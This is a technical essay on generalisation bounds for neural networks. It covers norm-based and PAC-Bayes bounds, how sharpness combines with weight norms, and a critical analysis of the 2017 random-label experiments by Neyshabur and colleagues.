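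Much of the increase in the norm comes from the random starting weights. Each new hidden unit adds its own, so the Frobenius norm of the first layer grows roughly with the square root of the width even before training. Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, separated the size of the starting weights from the change made by training. They trained two-layer networks with 8 to 32,768 hidden units on CIFAR-10 and other image sets. As the width grew, the first layer's norm eventually rose, but the distance between its trained and starting weights fell. In the widest networks, the trained weights pointed in nearly the same directions as the starting ones, because with so many random units available, each needs to change very little.

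They then proved a bound for two-layer networks that uses this distance in place of the first layer's full norm. Among the norm-based bounds they compared, it was the only one that kept falling as the networks got wider, even at about 100 million weights. But its value was still far too large to guarantee anything about the test error. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) continues this approach with a path norm measured from the starting weights. For two-layer networks, measuring from the starting weights largely resolves the puzzle about width without using sharpness.

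### Larger training sets

The distance from the starting weights grows with the amount of training data, which is a different problem. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained five-layer networks, 1,024 units wide, on MNIST training sets of different sizes. They used batches of one example and stopped each run when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. This stopping rule puts the outputs on a similar scale in every run, so a difference in margins can't account for the growth in distance.

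Test error fell as n^(−0.43), where n is the number of training examples, so ten times as much data cut it to about 37% of its previous value. The same increase in data made the distance from the starting weights at least 2.5 times as large and the product of spectral norms about ten times as large. Two prominent bounds multiply these quantities together and divide by the margin and √n. The numerator grew faster than the denominator, so the bounds increased almost fivefold. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, so the size of the effect depends on the training method.

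Nagarajan and Kolter trace the problem to uniform convergence, the technique behind these bounds. This technique takes a set of networks, such as all those with a norm below some limit, and bounds the gap between training error and test error for every network in the set at once. They constructed cases in which any such bound is nearly useless, even if the set includes only networks that training produces and that have very low test error.

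The simplest case is a linear classifier. Each input has a few informative coordinates and many more coordinates of random noise than there are training examples. After one gradient step from zero, the informative part adds 4 to every margin. The weights now also contain the noise from each training example, so the noise part adds about 32 to the margin on those examples and close to nothing on a new one. The margins are therefore about 36 in training and 4 in testing, and the classifier is almost always right.

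Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example changes those margins to 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets all of the altered examples wrong. The noise is symmetric, so the altered set is just as likely to occur as the original. A guarantee for all trained classifiers and all typical training sets must therefore cover this classifier paired with the altered set. The classifier's error is 100% on that set and almost 0% on new data, so the guarantee must allow for a difference of nearly 100%.

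Nagarajan and Kolter found similar behaviour in a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell apart points on two concentric spheres. Its test error fell as n^(−0.5), but it misclassified every point in a dataset made by moving each training point to the other sphere and switching its label.

A better norm can't avoid this obstacle. Nagarajan and Kolter show that the same obstacle applies to PAC-Bayes bounds, which combine the norm with sharpness, but they do not rule out useful bounds for networks trained with weight decay. Their result also concerns only guarantees, so a norm that gives a useless bound could still correctly rank networks trained on the same data by how well they generalise.

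*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) replies by applying uniform convergence to a simpler substitute for the trained predictor, then adding the differences between the two in training and test error. In linear regression, for example, the substitute is the smallest-norm fit to the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. This gives useful bounds in cases where uniform convergence fails for the original predictor. The method requires a suitable substitute, which is much harder to find for a deep network than for a linear model.

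Later work showed that not every norm has to grow with the data. *Closed-form ℓr norm scaling with data for overparameterized linear regression* (Zhang, 2025) considered linear models that fit the data with the smallest possible ℓp norm, which is the p-th root of the sum of the weights' absolute values, each raised to the power p. For p between 1 and 2, the ℓr norm of the solution levels off if r is above 2(p − 1) and keeps growing if r is below it. With p = 1.8, for example, the ℓ1 norm keeps growing and the ℓ1.7 norm levels off. Whether the solutions seem to become more complex therefore depends on which norm a researcher chooses.

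Bounds for deep networks have only partly improved. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) derives a separate bound for each trained network that is exponentially tighter than those based on products of spectral norms. But *Bound to Disagree* (2026) still describes norm-based bounds as generally vacuous, meaning they guarantee nothing, and notes that some correlate negatively with generalisation. *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2026) points to meaningful PAC-Bayes bounds based on Frobenius norms, but they cover two-layer networks with randomly perturbed weights. Versions for the unperturbed network again include a factor that grows with width.

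### Does training look for small norms?

Norms could still matter if training by itself favours solutions with small norms, a tendency called implicit regularisation. In linear regression, gradient descent from zero reaches the perfect fit with the smallest weight norm, and many researchers hoped that training neural networks would also minimise some norm. However, Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, found a case in which training makes every norm grow without limit.

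The task is to fill in the missing top-left entry of a two-by-two table whose other top entry is 1 and whose bottom row is 1 and 0. The model is a linear network, which produces the table by multiplying two or more matrices. Filling in 0 would give the table the smallest Frobenius norm. But with very small steps and suitably balanced starting weights, the determinant of the product keeps its original sign, which is positive for half of all random starts. The determinant is the top-left entry times the bottom-right entry, minus the product of the other two entries. Training brings that second product to 1, so when the bottom-right entry has fallen to 0.01, the top-left entry must exceed 100 to keep the determinant positive. When the determinant starts positive, the top-left entry therefore goes to infinity as the loss goes to zero, and the weight norm has to grow with it.

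Meanwhile the matrix gets closer to rank one, where one row is a multiple of the other. Low rank can be a better guide to the missing entry than a small norm. Suppose the known bottom-right entry is 0.01 instead of 0. Filling in 100 then gives a rank-one matrix. If the true matrix has rank one, 100 is correct and the smallest-norm answer of 0 is badly wrong. Razin and Cohen therefore proposed that training favours low rank, and found a similar tendency in experiments with tensors, which are arrays with more than two dimensions.

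The example shows that a small norm does not explain in general which solutions training finds, but it uses a linear network and the squared loss. For classifiers trained with cross-entropy, Lyu and Li prove that the direction of the weights approaches one that satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest normalised margin. Training such classifiers therefore tends towards a small norm relative to the margin, although the direction it approaches need not give the largest margin overall.

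## How does PAC-Bayes theory combine sharpness with the weight norm?

A PAC-Bayes bound is an upper limit on the average test loss of a network with random noise added to its weights. Neyshabur and colleagues showed that expected sharpness and the weight norm appear as separate terms in such a bound. The size of the noise determines how much each term contributes.

### Prior, posterior and KL divergence

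The theory deals with probability distributions over networks. A researcher fixes the prior before seeing the training data, for example by taking the weights to be independent and normally distributed around zero. The posterior may depend on the data, and here it is the distribution of the trained weights plus random noise.

KL divergence measures how far the posterior is from the prior. Suppose a single weight has the trained value w, and the prior and posterior are normal distributions with standard deviation σ, centred on 0 and w respectively. The KL divergence is then w²/(2σ²). For w = 3, it is 4.5 if σ = 1 but only 0.5 if σ = 3, because two wide distributions overlap more than two narrow ones the same distance apart. A large divergence means that networks like the trained one were very unlikely under the prior, so the weights must depend heavily on the training data.

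This limits the generalisation gap for the following reason. For any network chosen without looking at the data, the training loss is a fair estimate of the test loss. With m training examples and a loss between 0 and 1, the two usually differ by no more than about 1/√m. Training spoils this estimate by selecting weights that suit those particular examples. A standard inequality limits the harm: the posterior average of any quantity g is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the prior average of eᵍ. If g is the gap times a positive number λ, the prior average is easy to control, because the prior doesn't depend on the data. Dividing by λ gives the bound that Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2019), in *Normalized Flat Minima*, take as their starting point. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average gap is at most

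(KL + ln(1/δ))/λ + λ/2m.

The best λ reduces this to √(2(KL + ln(1/δ))/m), but λ must be fixed in advance, which makes the bound slightly larger. With 50,000 examples, a KL divergence of 1,000 limits the gap to about 0.2. A divergence of 100,000 gives a limit of about 2, which is uninformative because the gap can't exceed 1 when the loss is between 0 and 1.

### Deriving the bound

Neyshabur and colleagues start from a slightly different version. Let L be the perturbed network's average training loss and let K be 2(KL + ln(2m/δ))/(m − 1). The average test loss is then at most L + √(LK) + K. Three steps bring in sharpness and the norm:

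1. The loss is at most 1, so √(LK) is at most √K. If K is below 1, then K is also at most √K, and the last two terms add up to at most 2√K. This is at most 4√((KL + ln(2m/δ))/m). If K is 1 or more, that expression is above 1 and the bound holds trivially.
2. The perturbed network's average training loss equals the trained network's own training loss plus the average rise that the noise causes. That rise is the expected sharpness.
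3. The prior gives every weight a normal distribution around 0 with standard deviation σ, and the posterior adds noise of the same size to the trained weights w. The general formula for the KL divergence between normal distributions, which Cheng and colleagues write out, has terms for the difference in spread and a term for the distance between the centres. With equal spreads only the distance remains, and the divergence is ‖w‖²/2σ², where ‖w‖ is the weight norm.

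The result holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set:

average test loss of the perturbed network ≤ training loss + expected sharpness + 4√((‖w‖²/2σ² + ln(2m/δ))/m).

Low sharpness makes only one of these terms small. A flat network with large weights can still have a large bound.

The prior can be centred on the random starting weights instead of zero, because they don't depend on the training data either. This replaces the weight norm with the distance the weights moved during training. However, Tsuzuku and colleagues saw no advantage from this in deep networks.

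### Choosing the size of the noise

More noise usually raises the training loss further, so the sharpness term grows with σ. It also makes the prior and posterior overlap more, so the norm term shrinks. A simple calculation, offered here as an illustration and not as a theorem, shows where the two balance. For small noise, expected sharpness is about σ²T/2, where T is the Hessian trace. Without the logarithm, the two terms add up to

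σ²T/2 + 2√2‖w‖/(σ√m).

Setting the derivative with respect to σ to zero gives σ³ = 2√2‖w‖/(T√m). At that point the norm term is twice the sharpness term, and the sum is

3(‖w‖²T/m)^(1/3).

Halving the trace therefore lowers the sum by the same amount as halving the squared norm. If doubling the squared norm halves the trace, the sum does not change.

For example, suppose ‖w‖² = 1,000, T = 1,000 and m = 50,000:

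| Noise σ | Sharpness term | Norm term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 20 | 20.2 |
| 0.05 | 1.25 | 8 | 9.25 |
| 0.074 | 2.7 | 5.4 | 8.1 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 2 | 22 |

The lowest sum is about 8, so it guarantees nothing useful about a loss between 0 and 1. It is also outside the range where the approximation is valid, since such a loss can't rise by more than 1. Leaving out the logarithm makes little difference, because for δ = 0.05 it is about 14.5, while ‖w‖²/2σ² is about 92,000. The constant 4 matters more. Cheng and colleagues give a version whose last term is √((KL + ln(2√m/δ))/2m), which would reduce the sum to about 2.6. With the original constant, the same network would need more than 27 million training examples to bring the sum below 1.

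Dziugaite and Roy had minimised a bound of this kind numerically. Neyshabur and colleagues thought the way it adds the two terms was too loose for that, so they instead plotted sharpness against KL divergence at many noise levels.

### What rescaling does to the combination

Sharpness can change even when a network's function does not, and using the product ‖w‖²T removes one cause of this. If batch normalisation makes the function independent of the overall scale of the weights, multiplying them all by α multiplies ‖w‖² by α² and divides T by α², so the product stays the same.

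Rescaling layer by layer still changes the product of sharpness and the squared norm. In the two-weight model f(x) = abx, where the trace equals the squared norm, moving (a, b) from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) raises the product from 4 to about 10,000. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026), which studies the architecture behind most language models, claims only that simple rescalings that lower either sharpness or the norm often raise the other. This trade-off makes the combination more robust to rescaling than sharpness alone.

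Growing margins also remain a problem. In the one-weight logistic classifier, increasing the weight from 2 to 10 lowers w²T from 0.42 to 0.0045. Tsuzuku and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing each example's scores by their standard deviation before computing the loss.

To handle layer-by-layer rescaling, they give each layer its own noise size, σ_l. With λ fixed, a layer with weight matrix W_l adds approximately H_lσ_l² + ‖W_l‖²/(2λσ_l²) to the bound, where H_l is the layer's share of the Hessian trace. They leave out the factor of ½ in the sharpness term. Minimising this expression over σ_l gives a value proportional to √(‖W_l‖²H_l), and their combined measure is the sum of these square roots over all layers. At (10, 0.1), the two layers of the two-weight model contribute √(100 × 0.01) and √(0.01 × 100), for a total of 2, the same as at (1, 1). Rescaling a single hidden unit in a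 wider network can still change the sum, so a second version of the measure sets noise sizes for the rows and columns of each weight matrix.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues, 2025) keeps the usual bound and looks for the rescaling of the perturbed network that minimises it. Rescaling the noise along with the weights doesn't change the functions the perturbed network computes, so its losses stay the same and only the KL divergence changes. For a normal prior around zero, the paper proves that there is a single best rescaling and that adjusting one hidden unit at a time leads to it.

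They tested this on fully connected MNIST networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights and on a convolutional CIFAR-10 network with 5.2 million. The search typically cut the KL divergence to about a quarter and halved the bound, as expected, since the bound depends on the square root of the divergence. Some bounds fell from above 1 to below 1 and so became informative.

A more thorough solution is to measure the divergence between distributions over functions instead of weights. Cheng and colleagues note that this divergence is never larger than the one between weights, but it is hard to compute, so they approximate both distributions as normal with equal spread and centre the prior on zero. The divergence is then proportional to the squared size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs.

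They first subtract the mean score for each input, because adding the same number to every score doesn't affect the predicted probabilities. Scores of 7, 4 and 1 become 3, 0 and −3. The size of these centred outputs is the function norm, which doesn't depend on how the weights represent the function. Because of the approximations, a bound that uses this norm is no longer guaranteed to hold.

### Keeping the prior independent of the data

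The derivation assumes a prior that doesn't depend on the training data. Choosing the best σ after training violates this assumption, because σ is also the width of the prior. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) corrects for this by accounting for a search over up to 20,000 values of σ listed in advance. If the bound for each value fails with probability at most δ/20,000, then all the bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, and a researcher may use the best one. The search adds only ln 20,000, or about 10, to the KL divergence.

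Tsuzuku and colleagues let each layer's σ be any positive floating-point number. For 32-bit numbers, this adds about 21 per layer, which is still small compared with a divergence in the thousands.

Scaling the noise to each weight causes a more serious problem. Neyshabur and colleagues suggest giving weight i noise with standard deviation σ_i = α|w_i| + β and replacing the norm term ‖w‖²/2σ² with the sum of w_i²/2σ_i². That sum is the KL divergence only if the prior for each weight also has standard deviation σ_i. The prior then depends on the trained weights, and therefore on the data, but they require a prior that is independent of the data. The result is therefore not a valid bound.

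The substitution also removes much of the information about scale. If α = 0.1 and β = 0, every non-zero weight contributes 50 whatever its size, so the sum depends only on the number of non-zero weights. A positive β preserves some dependence on scale, but mainly for small weights. In their experiments the noise was α(10|w_i| + 1), so increasing a weight from 1 to 10 raises its contribution by only about 19%.

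The posterior noise may depend on the trained weights, provided the prior's width doesn't. For a weight of 1 with noise of 0.1, matching the prior's width to the noise adds 50 to the KL divergence. A prior of width 1, fixed beforehand, adds about 2.3 by the general formula for normal distributions. A valid bound can therefore be smaller than the invalid one, but it again depends on the scale of the weights. Rouchouse and colleagues give an example with one hidden unit, a fixed prior and noise equal to the size of each weight. When they multiply the incoming weight by a large factor and divide the outgoing weight by the same factor, the KL divergence grows as the square of that factor.

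Choosing a separate prior width for every weight after training doesn't solve the problem either. Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that the penalty for searching over widths grows with the number of widths, which makes the bound little better than counting parameters. A layer connecting 1,000 units to another 1,000 would need a million widths, whereas their row-and-column version needs 2,000.

### From the perturbed network to the trained one

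Users run the trained network without noise, but the bound covers only the perturbed one. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, derive the exact cost of moving from one to the other. Noise raises the average loss on new data as well as on the training data, and subtracting the rise on new data from the perturbed network's test loss gives the trained network's test loss. The bound then becomes

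test loss of the trained network ≤ training loss + (expected sharpness on the training data − expected sharpness on new data) + KL term.

If noise raises the loss equally on training and test data, sharpness cancels out of the bound and only the KL term is left. The size of the noise still matters, because the KL divergence depends on it.

Measuring the difference in sharpness exactly requires the full distribution of new data, so Lemire Paquin and colleagues bound it for all networks in a class whose weight norm is at most R. For smooth losses and networks, the main term of the bound again multiplies parameter scale by flatness. It is proportional to Rσ/√m times a flatness measure for that class, built from the first and second derivatives of the scores with respect to the weights.

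Earlier methods use margins instead. One keeps only noise that changes every score by less than a quarter of a chosen margin γ. Any example the trained network gets wrong then has a margin below γ/2 in the perturbed network, so a limit on the number of examples with margins below γ/2 also limits the trained network's errors. Gradient descent can't minimise this number directly because it changes in jumps, whereas the new bound can use the training loss itself.

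However tight the conversion, the result is only an upper limit on the generalisation gap. A network with a bound of 8 could have a gap of 0.1, while one with a bound of 4 has a gap of 0.3, so a smaller bound doesn't prove better generalisation. Only experiments can show whether the bound ranks trained networks correctly.

Bounds that use only sharpness can also become vacuous. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) finds that this happens to guarantees covering every network with a Hessian trace below some limit, once the limit is large enough. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) presents a PAC-Bayes bound as proof that flatter minima generalise better. Its sharpness measure is designed not to change under rescaling, but the bound as printed gets smaller as sharpness increases, the opposite of what the paper claims. The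 derivation also treats the distance between the starting and trained weights as a constant, although this distance is the bound's measure of scale.

### What keeps sharpness small

In a linear model, according to Neyshabur and colleagues, sharpness depends only on the norm, but two deep networks with the same norm can differ greatly in sharpness. Their Theorem 1 gives three conditions that together keep the expected sharpness of a ReLU network under control:

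- Neighbouring layers interact strongly. If one layer sends most of its signal to units that the next layer ignores, the outputs are small, and noise that reconnects the layers can change them by a large proportion.
- Few hidden units are close to the point where they switch on or off, so a little noise switches only a few of them.
- No hidden unit has much larger incoming weights than is typical for its layer. Otherwise, noise in earlier layers could switch on such a unit and change the output abruptly.

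Under these conditions, the bound on sharpness depends on the size of the noise in each layer relative to that layer's weights. Let γ_i be this ratio for layer i, multiplied by a constant that is larger when the layers interact weakly. For a network with d layers, the first part of the bound is (1 + γ₁)(1 + γ₂)…(1 + γ_d) − 1, times the average size of the outputs. A second part, for units that switch on or off, has a similar form. With 20 layers and every γ_i equal to 0.1, the product minus one is about 5.7. Dividing the noise by the number of layers reduces every γ_i to 0.005 and the product minus one to about 0.1. The norm term then increases, but only in proportion to depth, whereas many norm-based bounds grow exponentially with depth.

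Neyshabur and colleagues checked the three conditions on a ten-layer network trained on MNIST, with 1,000 hidden units per layer, and found that all of them held with moderate constants. The theorem therefore describes a realistic way for a network to be flat, but it doesn't give a useful guarantee. Making the noise proportional to each layer's norm cancels the norms in the KL term and leaves the number of weights. This network has more than 10 million weights for 60,000 training images, so the KL term is about 13 even with every other factor set to 1. The prior's width also depends on the trained norms, which a valid bound would have to allow for.

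In *A PAC-Bayesian Link Between Generalisation and Flat Minima*, Haddouche, Viallard and colleagues (2025) derive bounds that do not depend explicitly on the number of weights. They combine PAC-Bayes theory with inequalities that use gradients to limit how much a quantity varies under random noise. For example, under normal noise with standard deviation σ, the variance of the loss is at most σ² times its average squared gradient. Gradients stay small throughout a flat region, so these bounds measure flatness by the slope of the loss around the solution instead of the curvature at a single point.

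*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* constructs a transformer by hand and calculates limits on its sharpness and norm, instead of measuring a trained network. An idealised learner that minimises a weighted sum of training loss, sharpness and norm must reach a total at least as low as the hand-built transformer's, and this also limits the learner's PAC-Bayes bound. The argument depends on penalising both sharpness and norm, so it applies to ordinary training only to the extent that such training also favours flat solutions with small norms.

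## What did the 2017 random-label experiments show?

Neyshabur and colleagues tested the combination of sharpness and norm on networks that had memorised random labels. In the first experiment, they compared networks trained on true labels with networks trained on random ones. In the second, they added more and more randomly labelled images to a training set of 10,000 correctly labelled ones. The resulting networks all fit the same correct labels but generalised progressively worse. Tsuzuku and colleagues credit Neyshabur and colleagues, along with Dziugaite and Roy, with showing that flatness isn't enough and that the scale of the parameters should be small too.

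### The network and the measurements

Both experiments used CIFAR-10 and a modified version of VGG, a standard convolutional image classifier. The network has four pairs of convolutional layers, with 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels respectively, followed by a layer of 512 hidden units and a linear output layer. It has roughly 5 million weights. The convolutional layers use batch normalisation, and each pair is followed by dropout, which switches off random units during training.

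The experiments used SGD with batches of 64, a fixed step size of 0.01, momentum of 0.9 (each step retains 90% of the previous one) and no weight decay. Training continued until the cross-entropy loss fell below 0.0001. Using the same stopping point for every network is important because the norm also depends on how long training runs. Every network classified its training images perfectly, so the generalisation gap in error equals the test error.

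For worst-case sharpness, each weight w could move by up to 0.0005(|w| + 1), a form of limit that Keskar and colleagues had suggested. The search started from the trained weights and took 2,000 SGD steps towards higher loss. This search can miss the highest loss within these limits, so it may underestimate worst-case sharpness.

To measure expected sharpness, they added normally distributed noise with standard deviation α(10|w| + 1) to each weight w. They averaged the rise in loss over 1,000 of these perturbations, testing each on a batch of 64 images. They repeated this for many values of α and calculated a KL divergence for each, as the sum over all weights of (w/(10|w| + 1))², divided by α².

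They also calculated four norms: the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, the product of their spectral norms, and the ℓ1 and ℓ2 path norms. They divided each norm by the fifth-percentile margin. Using other percentiles from 0.1 to 10 hardly changed the results.

### True labels against random labels

The first experiment compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes, up to all 50,000 training images, with either true or random labels. Networks trained on random labels can only guess on new images, so a good complexity measure should be higher for them than for networks trained on true labels.

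Neyshabur and colleagues also expected complexity to grow faster with the number of images when the labels are random. The network must memorise each extra random label, so complexity should rise almost in proportion to the number of images. With true labels, what the network has already learned should apply to most of the extra images, so complexity should rise only a little.

All four norms were higher for random labels at every training-set size, and the gap widened as the training set grew. The difference in growth was clearest for the product of Frobenius norms and the ℓ2 path norm. Only the order of the networks is informative, because the absolute values have no practical meaning. In the bounds behind these norms, complexity corresponds roughly to the number of examples needed to guarantee generalisation, and the scale for the product of Frobenius norms is marked at 10²⁰.

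Worst-case sharpness ranked the networks correctly on the larger training sets but wrongly on the smaller ones, where the networks trained on random labels were flatter. Neyshabur and colleagues mistakenly describe these smaller cases as "networks of smaller size" in the paper's text. The figure's caption refers to one VGG network trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, and the horizontal axis in the published version shows the size of the training set, from 10,000 to 50,000. Neyshabur's 2017 doctoral thesis, *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, reports both experiments again but omits the sentence containing this error. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about small networks.

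The paper attributes the failure to scale, since rescaling the weights can raise or lower sharpness artificially. The measure does depend on scale, because a weight of 0.01 can move by about 5% of its size but a weight of 1 can move by only 0.1%, which makes the test milder for a network with larger weights. However, this doesn't easily explain why sharpness failed where it did. Sharpness ranked the two kinds of network correctly on the largest training sets, where their norms differed most and scale should have distorted the comparison most. The random-label networks' sensitivity to noise may have grown even faster than their weights, but the experiment did not separate the two effects.

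A conference reviewer of Neyshabur and colleagues' paper asked why this plot should show that sharpness is unstable, and suggested that the later experiments were better evidence.

### How to read a bi-criteria plot

Neyshabur and colleagues used bi-criteria plots to look at sharpness and the norm together. These plots show expected sharpness on the vertical axis and KL divergence on the horizontal axis. Each curve represents one trained network, and each point on it represents one value of α. Adding noise raises expected sharpness and lowers the KL divergence, so a curve runs from the upper left to the lower right. A network with a lower curve has less expected sharpness at the same KL divergence.

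Here are two invented networks, T trained on true labels and R on random ones:

| | T: expected sharpness | T: KL divergence | R: expected sharpness | R: KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.002 | 0.020 | 100 million | 0.016 | 250 million |
| α = 0.004 | 0.080 | 25 million | 0.064 | 62.5 million |

At each noise level α, R is flatter than T, so sharpness alone would predict that R, the network that memorised random labels, generalises better. But R's KL divergence is two and a half times as large as T's. For small noise, expected sharpness is proportional to α² and KL divergence to 1/α², so their product is constant along each curve. The product is 2 million for T and 4 million for R, so R's curve is above T's throughout this range. At an expected sharpness of 0.05, for example, the KL divergence is 40 million for T and 80 million for R. With larger noise, sharpness is no longer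 proportional to α² and curves can cross, in which case the plot gives no overall ranking.

Neyshabur and colleagues drew such curves for training sets of 5,000, 10,000, 30,000 and 50,000 images. The curves were significantly lower for true labels than for random ones. A larger training set also shifted the curves much more for random labels, which matches the expected growth in complexity. At an expected sharpness of 0.05, the random-label networks had a larger norm, weighted as in the KL divergence, than the true-label ones.

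### Ten thousand correct labels and a growing set of random ones

The first experiment compares two extremes, and the second covers the range between them. In the second, Neyshabur and colleagues trained a VGG network on a fixed set of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with their true labels, together with a "confusion set" of other CIFAR-10 images with random labels. They varied the size of the confusion set in steps of 1,000, up to 5,000 images.

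A network this large can fit all its training data, so each of the six reached zero error on the 10,000 correctly labelled images. Training error therefore can't distinguish them, but their test error rose with the size of the confusion set. A complexity measure would be most useful in a case like this, where several networks fit the same data perfectly but some generalise better than others.

The norms rose with test error, but worst-case sharpness again did not track it. In the bi-criteria plot, networks with higher test error had a larger KL divergence at the same expected sharpness, so the two measures together ranked the networks correctly.

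Neyshabur and colleagues do not say which of the four norms worked best here. A reviewer of their paper concluded that the spectral and ℓ2 path norms were the best measures, because they seemed to follow test error both in this experiment and in the one on wider MNIST networks.

The test is also easier to pass than it looks, because the six networks differ only in the number of randomly labelled images in their training data. Any quantity that rises with that number ranks them perfectly. Even the total number of training images does, since it rises from 10,000 to 15,000, yet it contains no information about the trained weights. Norms also tend to grow with the amount of training data, so some of their increase could come from the extra images rather than the random labels. The first experiment makes this less likely, because its norms grew more slowly when the added labels were true. Adding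 up to 5,000 correctly labelled images to the same 10,000 would have tested this directly.

### Did the combination do better than its parts?

Across both experiments, the results were as follows:

| Measure | True against random labels | Growing confusion set |
|---|---|---|
| Norm divided by margin | Right order at every size | Rose with test error |
| Worst-case sharpness | Wrong order on small training sets | Did not follow test error |
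| Expected sharpness with KL divergence | Right order | Right order |

Neyshabur and colleagues write that looking at sharpness and norms jointly makes "a better predictor for the generalization error". The joint measure does predict better than worst-case sharpness, but the norms had already passed both tests on their own. The experiments are therefore evidence that sharpness needs to be combined with a measure of scale, but they don't show that adding sharpness improves on the norms. Showing that would require finding that, among networks with similar norms, the flatter ones generalise better. The MNIST width experiment came closest to testing this, because most of the norms stopped following test error in the wider networks, but the joint measure failed there as well.

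Even the evidence that sharpness needs to be combined with scale is less direct than the table suggests. The measure that failed was worst-case sharpness, but the combination that succeeded used expected sharpness, which perturbs the weights differently. A weight of 1 can move about twice as far as a weight of 0.01 in the worst-case search, but it receives ten times as much noise in the random test. Neyshabur and colleagues did not plot expected sharpness alone at a fixed noise level, and it might have ranked the networks correctly without the norm.

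The bi-criteria plots can't rule this out. Suppose a third network, Q, has an expected sharpness of 0.04 and a KL divergence of 100 million at α = 0.002. Their product is 4 million, so for small noise Q has exactly the same curve as R. At an expected sharpness of 0.05, for example, both have a KL divergence of 80 million, twice that of T. R's curve lies above T's because R has a larger norm. Q has the same KL divergence as T at each noise level, so its curve is higher only because it is twice as sharp.

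The finding that random labels need "higher norm" at equal sharpness has two possible explanations. The weights may be larger, or the network may be more sensitive and so need a smaller α to keep the sharpness at 0.05. Because the KL divergence is divided by α², a smaller α raises it even if the weights are no larger. Marking α at each point on the curves would have shown how much each factor contributed.

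### Three different norms

What the experiments establish about scale also depends on what counts as the norm. The norm in the PAC-Bayes bound is the ordinary weight norm. The "ℓ2 norm" that separated true from random labels is the product of the layers' squared Frobenius norms, divided by the squared margin. If each of the network's ten layers grows by 10% and the margin stays the same, the ordinary norm also grows by 10%, but this product becomes 6.7 times as large. The bi-criteria plots use a third quantity, in which each weight is divided by 10|w| + 1. Cheng and colleagues describe the 2017 study as combining expected sharpness with an ℓ2 norm, but the quantity it plotted against sharpness levels off as weights grow:

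| Weight | Contribution to the squared weight norm | Contribution to the plotted KL divergence, times α² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00008 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.0083 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.0098 |

A weight of 10 contributes 10,000 times as much as a weight of 0.1 to the squared norm, but only about four times as much to the plotted quantity. No weight can contribute more than 0.01. If most weights were above 1, the sum would depend mainly on the number of weights, so it would be almost the same for true and random labels. Any difference between the curves would then come from sharpness.

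The weights of this network are probably much smaller than that. Each unit in its last convolutional layer has 4,608 incoming weights, and a common initialisation method would give them a typical size of about 0.02. Doubling a weight from 0.02 to 0.04 multiplies its contribution by 2.9, compared with 4 for the squared norm, so the plotted quantity still contains much information about scale. The exact amount depends on the sizes of the trained weights, which the paper does not give.

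Batch normalisation makes this harder to judge. Neyshabur and colleagues converted each network into one without it before calculating the norms, but they do not say whether they did the same before adding noise or calculating the KL divergence. The KL divergence and the effect of the noise both depend on the size of each weight, so the choice could change the curves.

The plotted quantity doesn't give a valid bound because the noise depends on the trained weights. Its values are also too large for a useful guarantee. The KL axis extends to 300 million in the first experiment and 50 million in the second. With 50,000 training images, a KL divergence of 100 million would make the last term of the bound more than 100, while the loss can't exceed 1. The curves can still be used to rank networks as a rule of thumb, but the ranking doesn't follow from the theorem.

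### Is it fair to compare networks trained on different labels?

Andriushchenko and colleagues avoid comparisons of this kind. They argue that the case for flatness concerns the shape of one loss surface, and that measuring sharpness on a different set of training points changes the surface. They therefore compare only networks with the same architecture and training set, and exclude tests with different amounts of label noise, citing the 2017 paper as an example of such tests.

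The objection clearly applies to the first experiment, in which the two kinds of network have different labels and so different losses. Whether it applies to the second depends on which images Neyshabur and colleagues used to measure sharpness. If they used only the 10,000 correctly labelled images, all six networks share a loss surface. If they also included the confusion set, each network has its own. They call the 10,000 images the "training set", which suggests that they used only those, but they do not state this explicitly.

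The objection is stronger against flatness as a geometric idea than against a measure derived from PAC-Bayes theory. A PAC-Bayes bound holds for any data distribution, including one with random labels. The network that memorised the random labels has a large generalisation gap, so a valid bound on that gap must also be large. Checking whether the bound's terms reflect this is a reasonable minimum test, even if the result doesn't carry over to networks trained on ordinary data.

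Another design avoids the problem by removing the random labels before training ends. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) first trains a network to memorise random labels and then trains it on the true ones. The resulting network has zero training loss but only 48% test accuracy. Ordinary training reaches better solutions using the same images and true labels, so the good and poor solutions share a loss surface.

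Training then continued from the poor solution, using a version of SGD that adds noise to the labels. The network moved to a much flatter solution, measured by the Hessian trace, and its test accuracy came within 1% of what ordinary SGD reaches. Flatness and generalisation therefore improved together on a single loss surface. But the plots show only the trace and the test accuracy, so we can't tell from them whether parameter scale changed as well.

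### How much weight the experiments can bear

Cheng and colleagues call the 2017 study "primarily qualitative", and its aim was to show that sharpness needs a second factor. The results are shown as trends in plots, with no correlation coefficient or other score for how well each measure ranks the networks. Both random-label experiments use one dataset, one architecture and one set of training settings. The networks differ only in their labels and the number of training images, whereas in practice researchers want to compare networks trained on the same data with different batch sizes, step sizes or optimisers.

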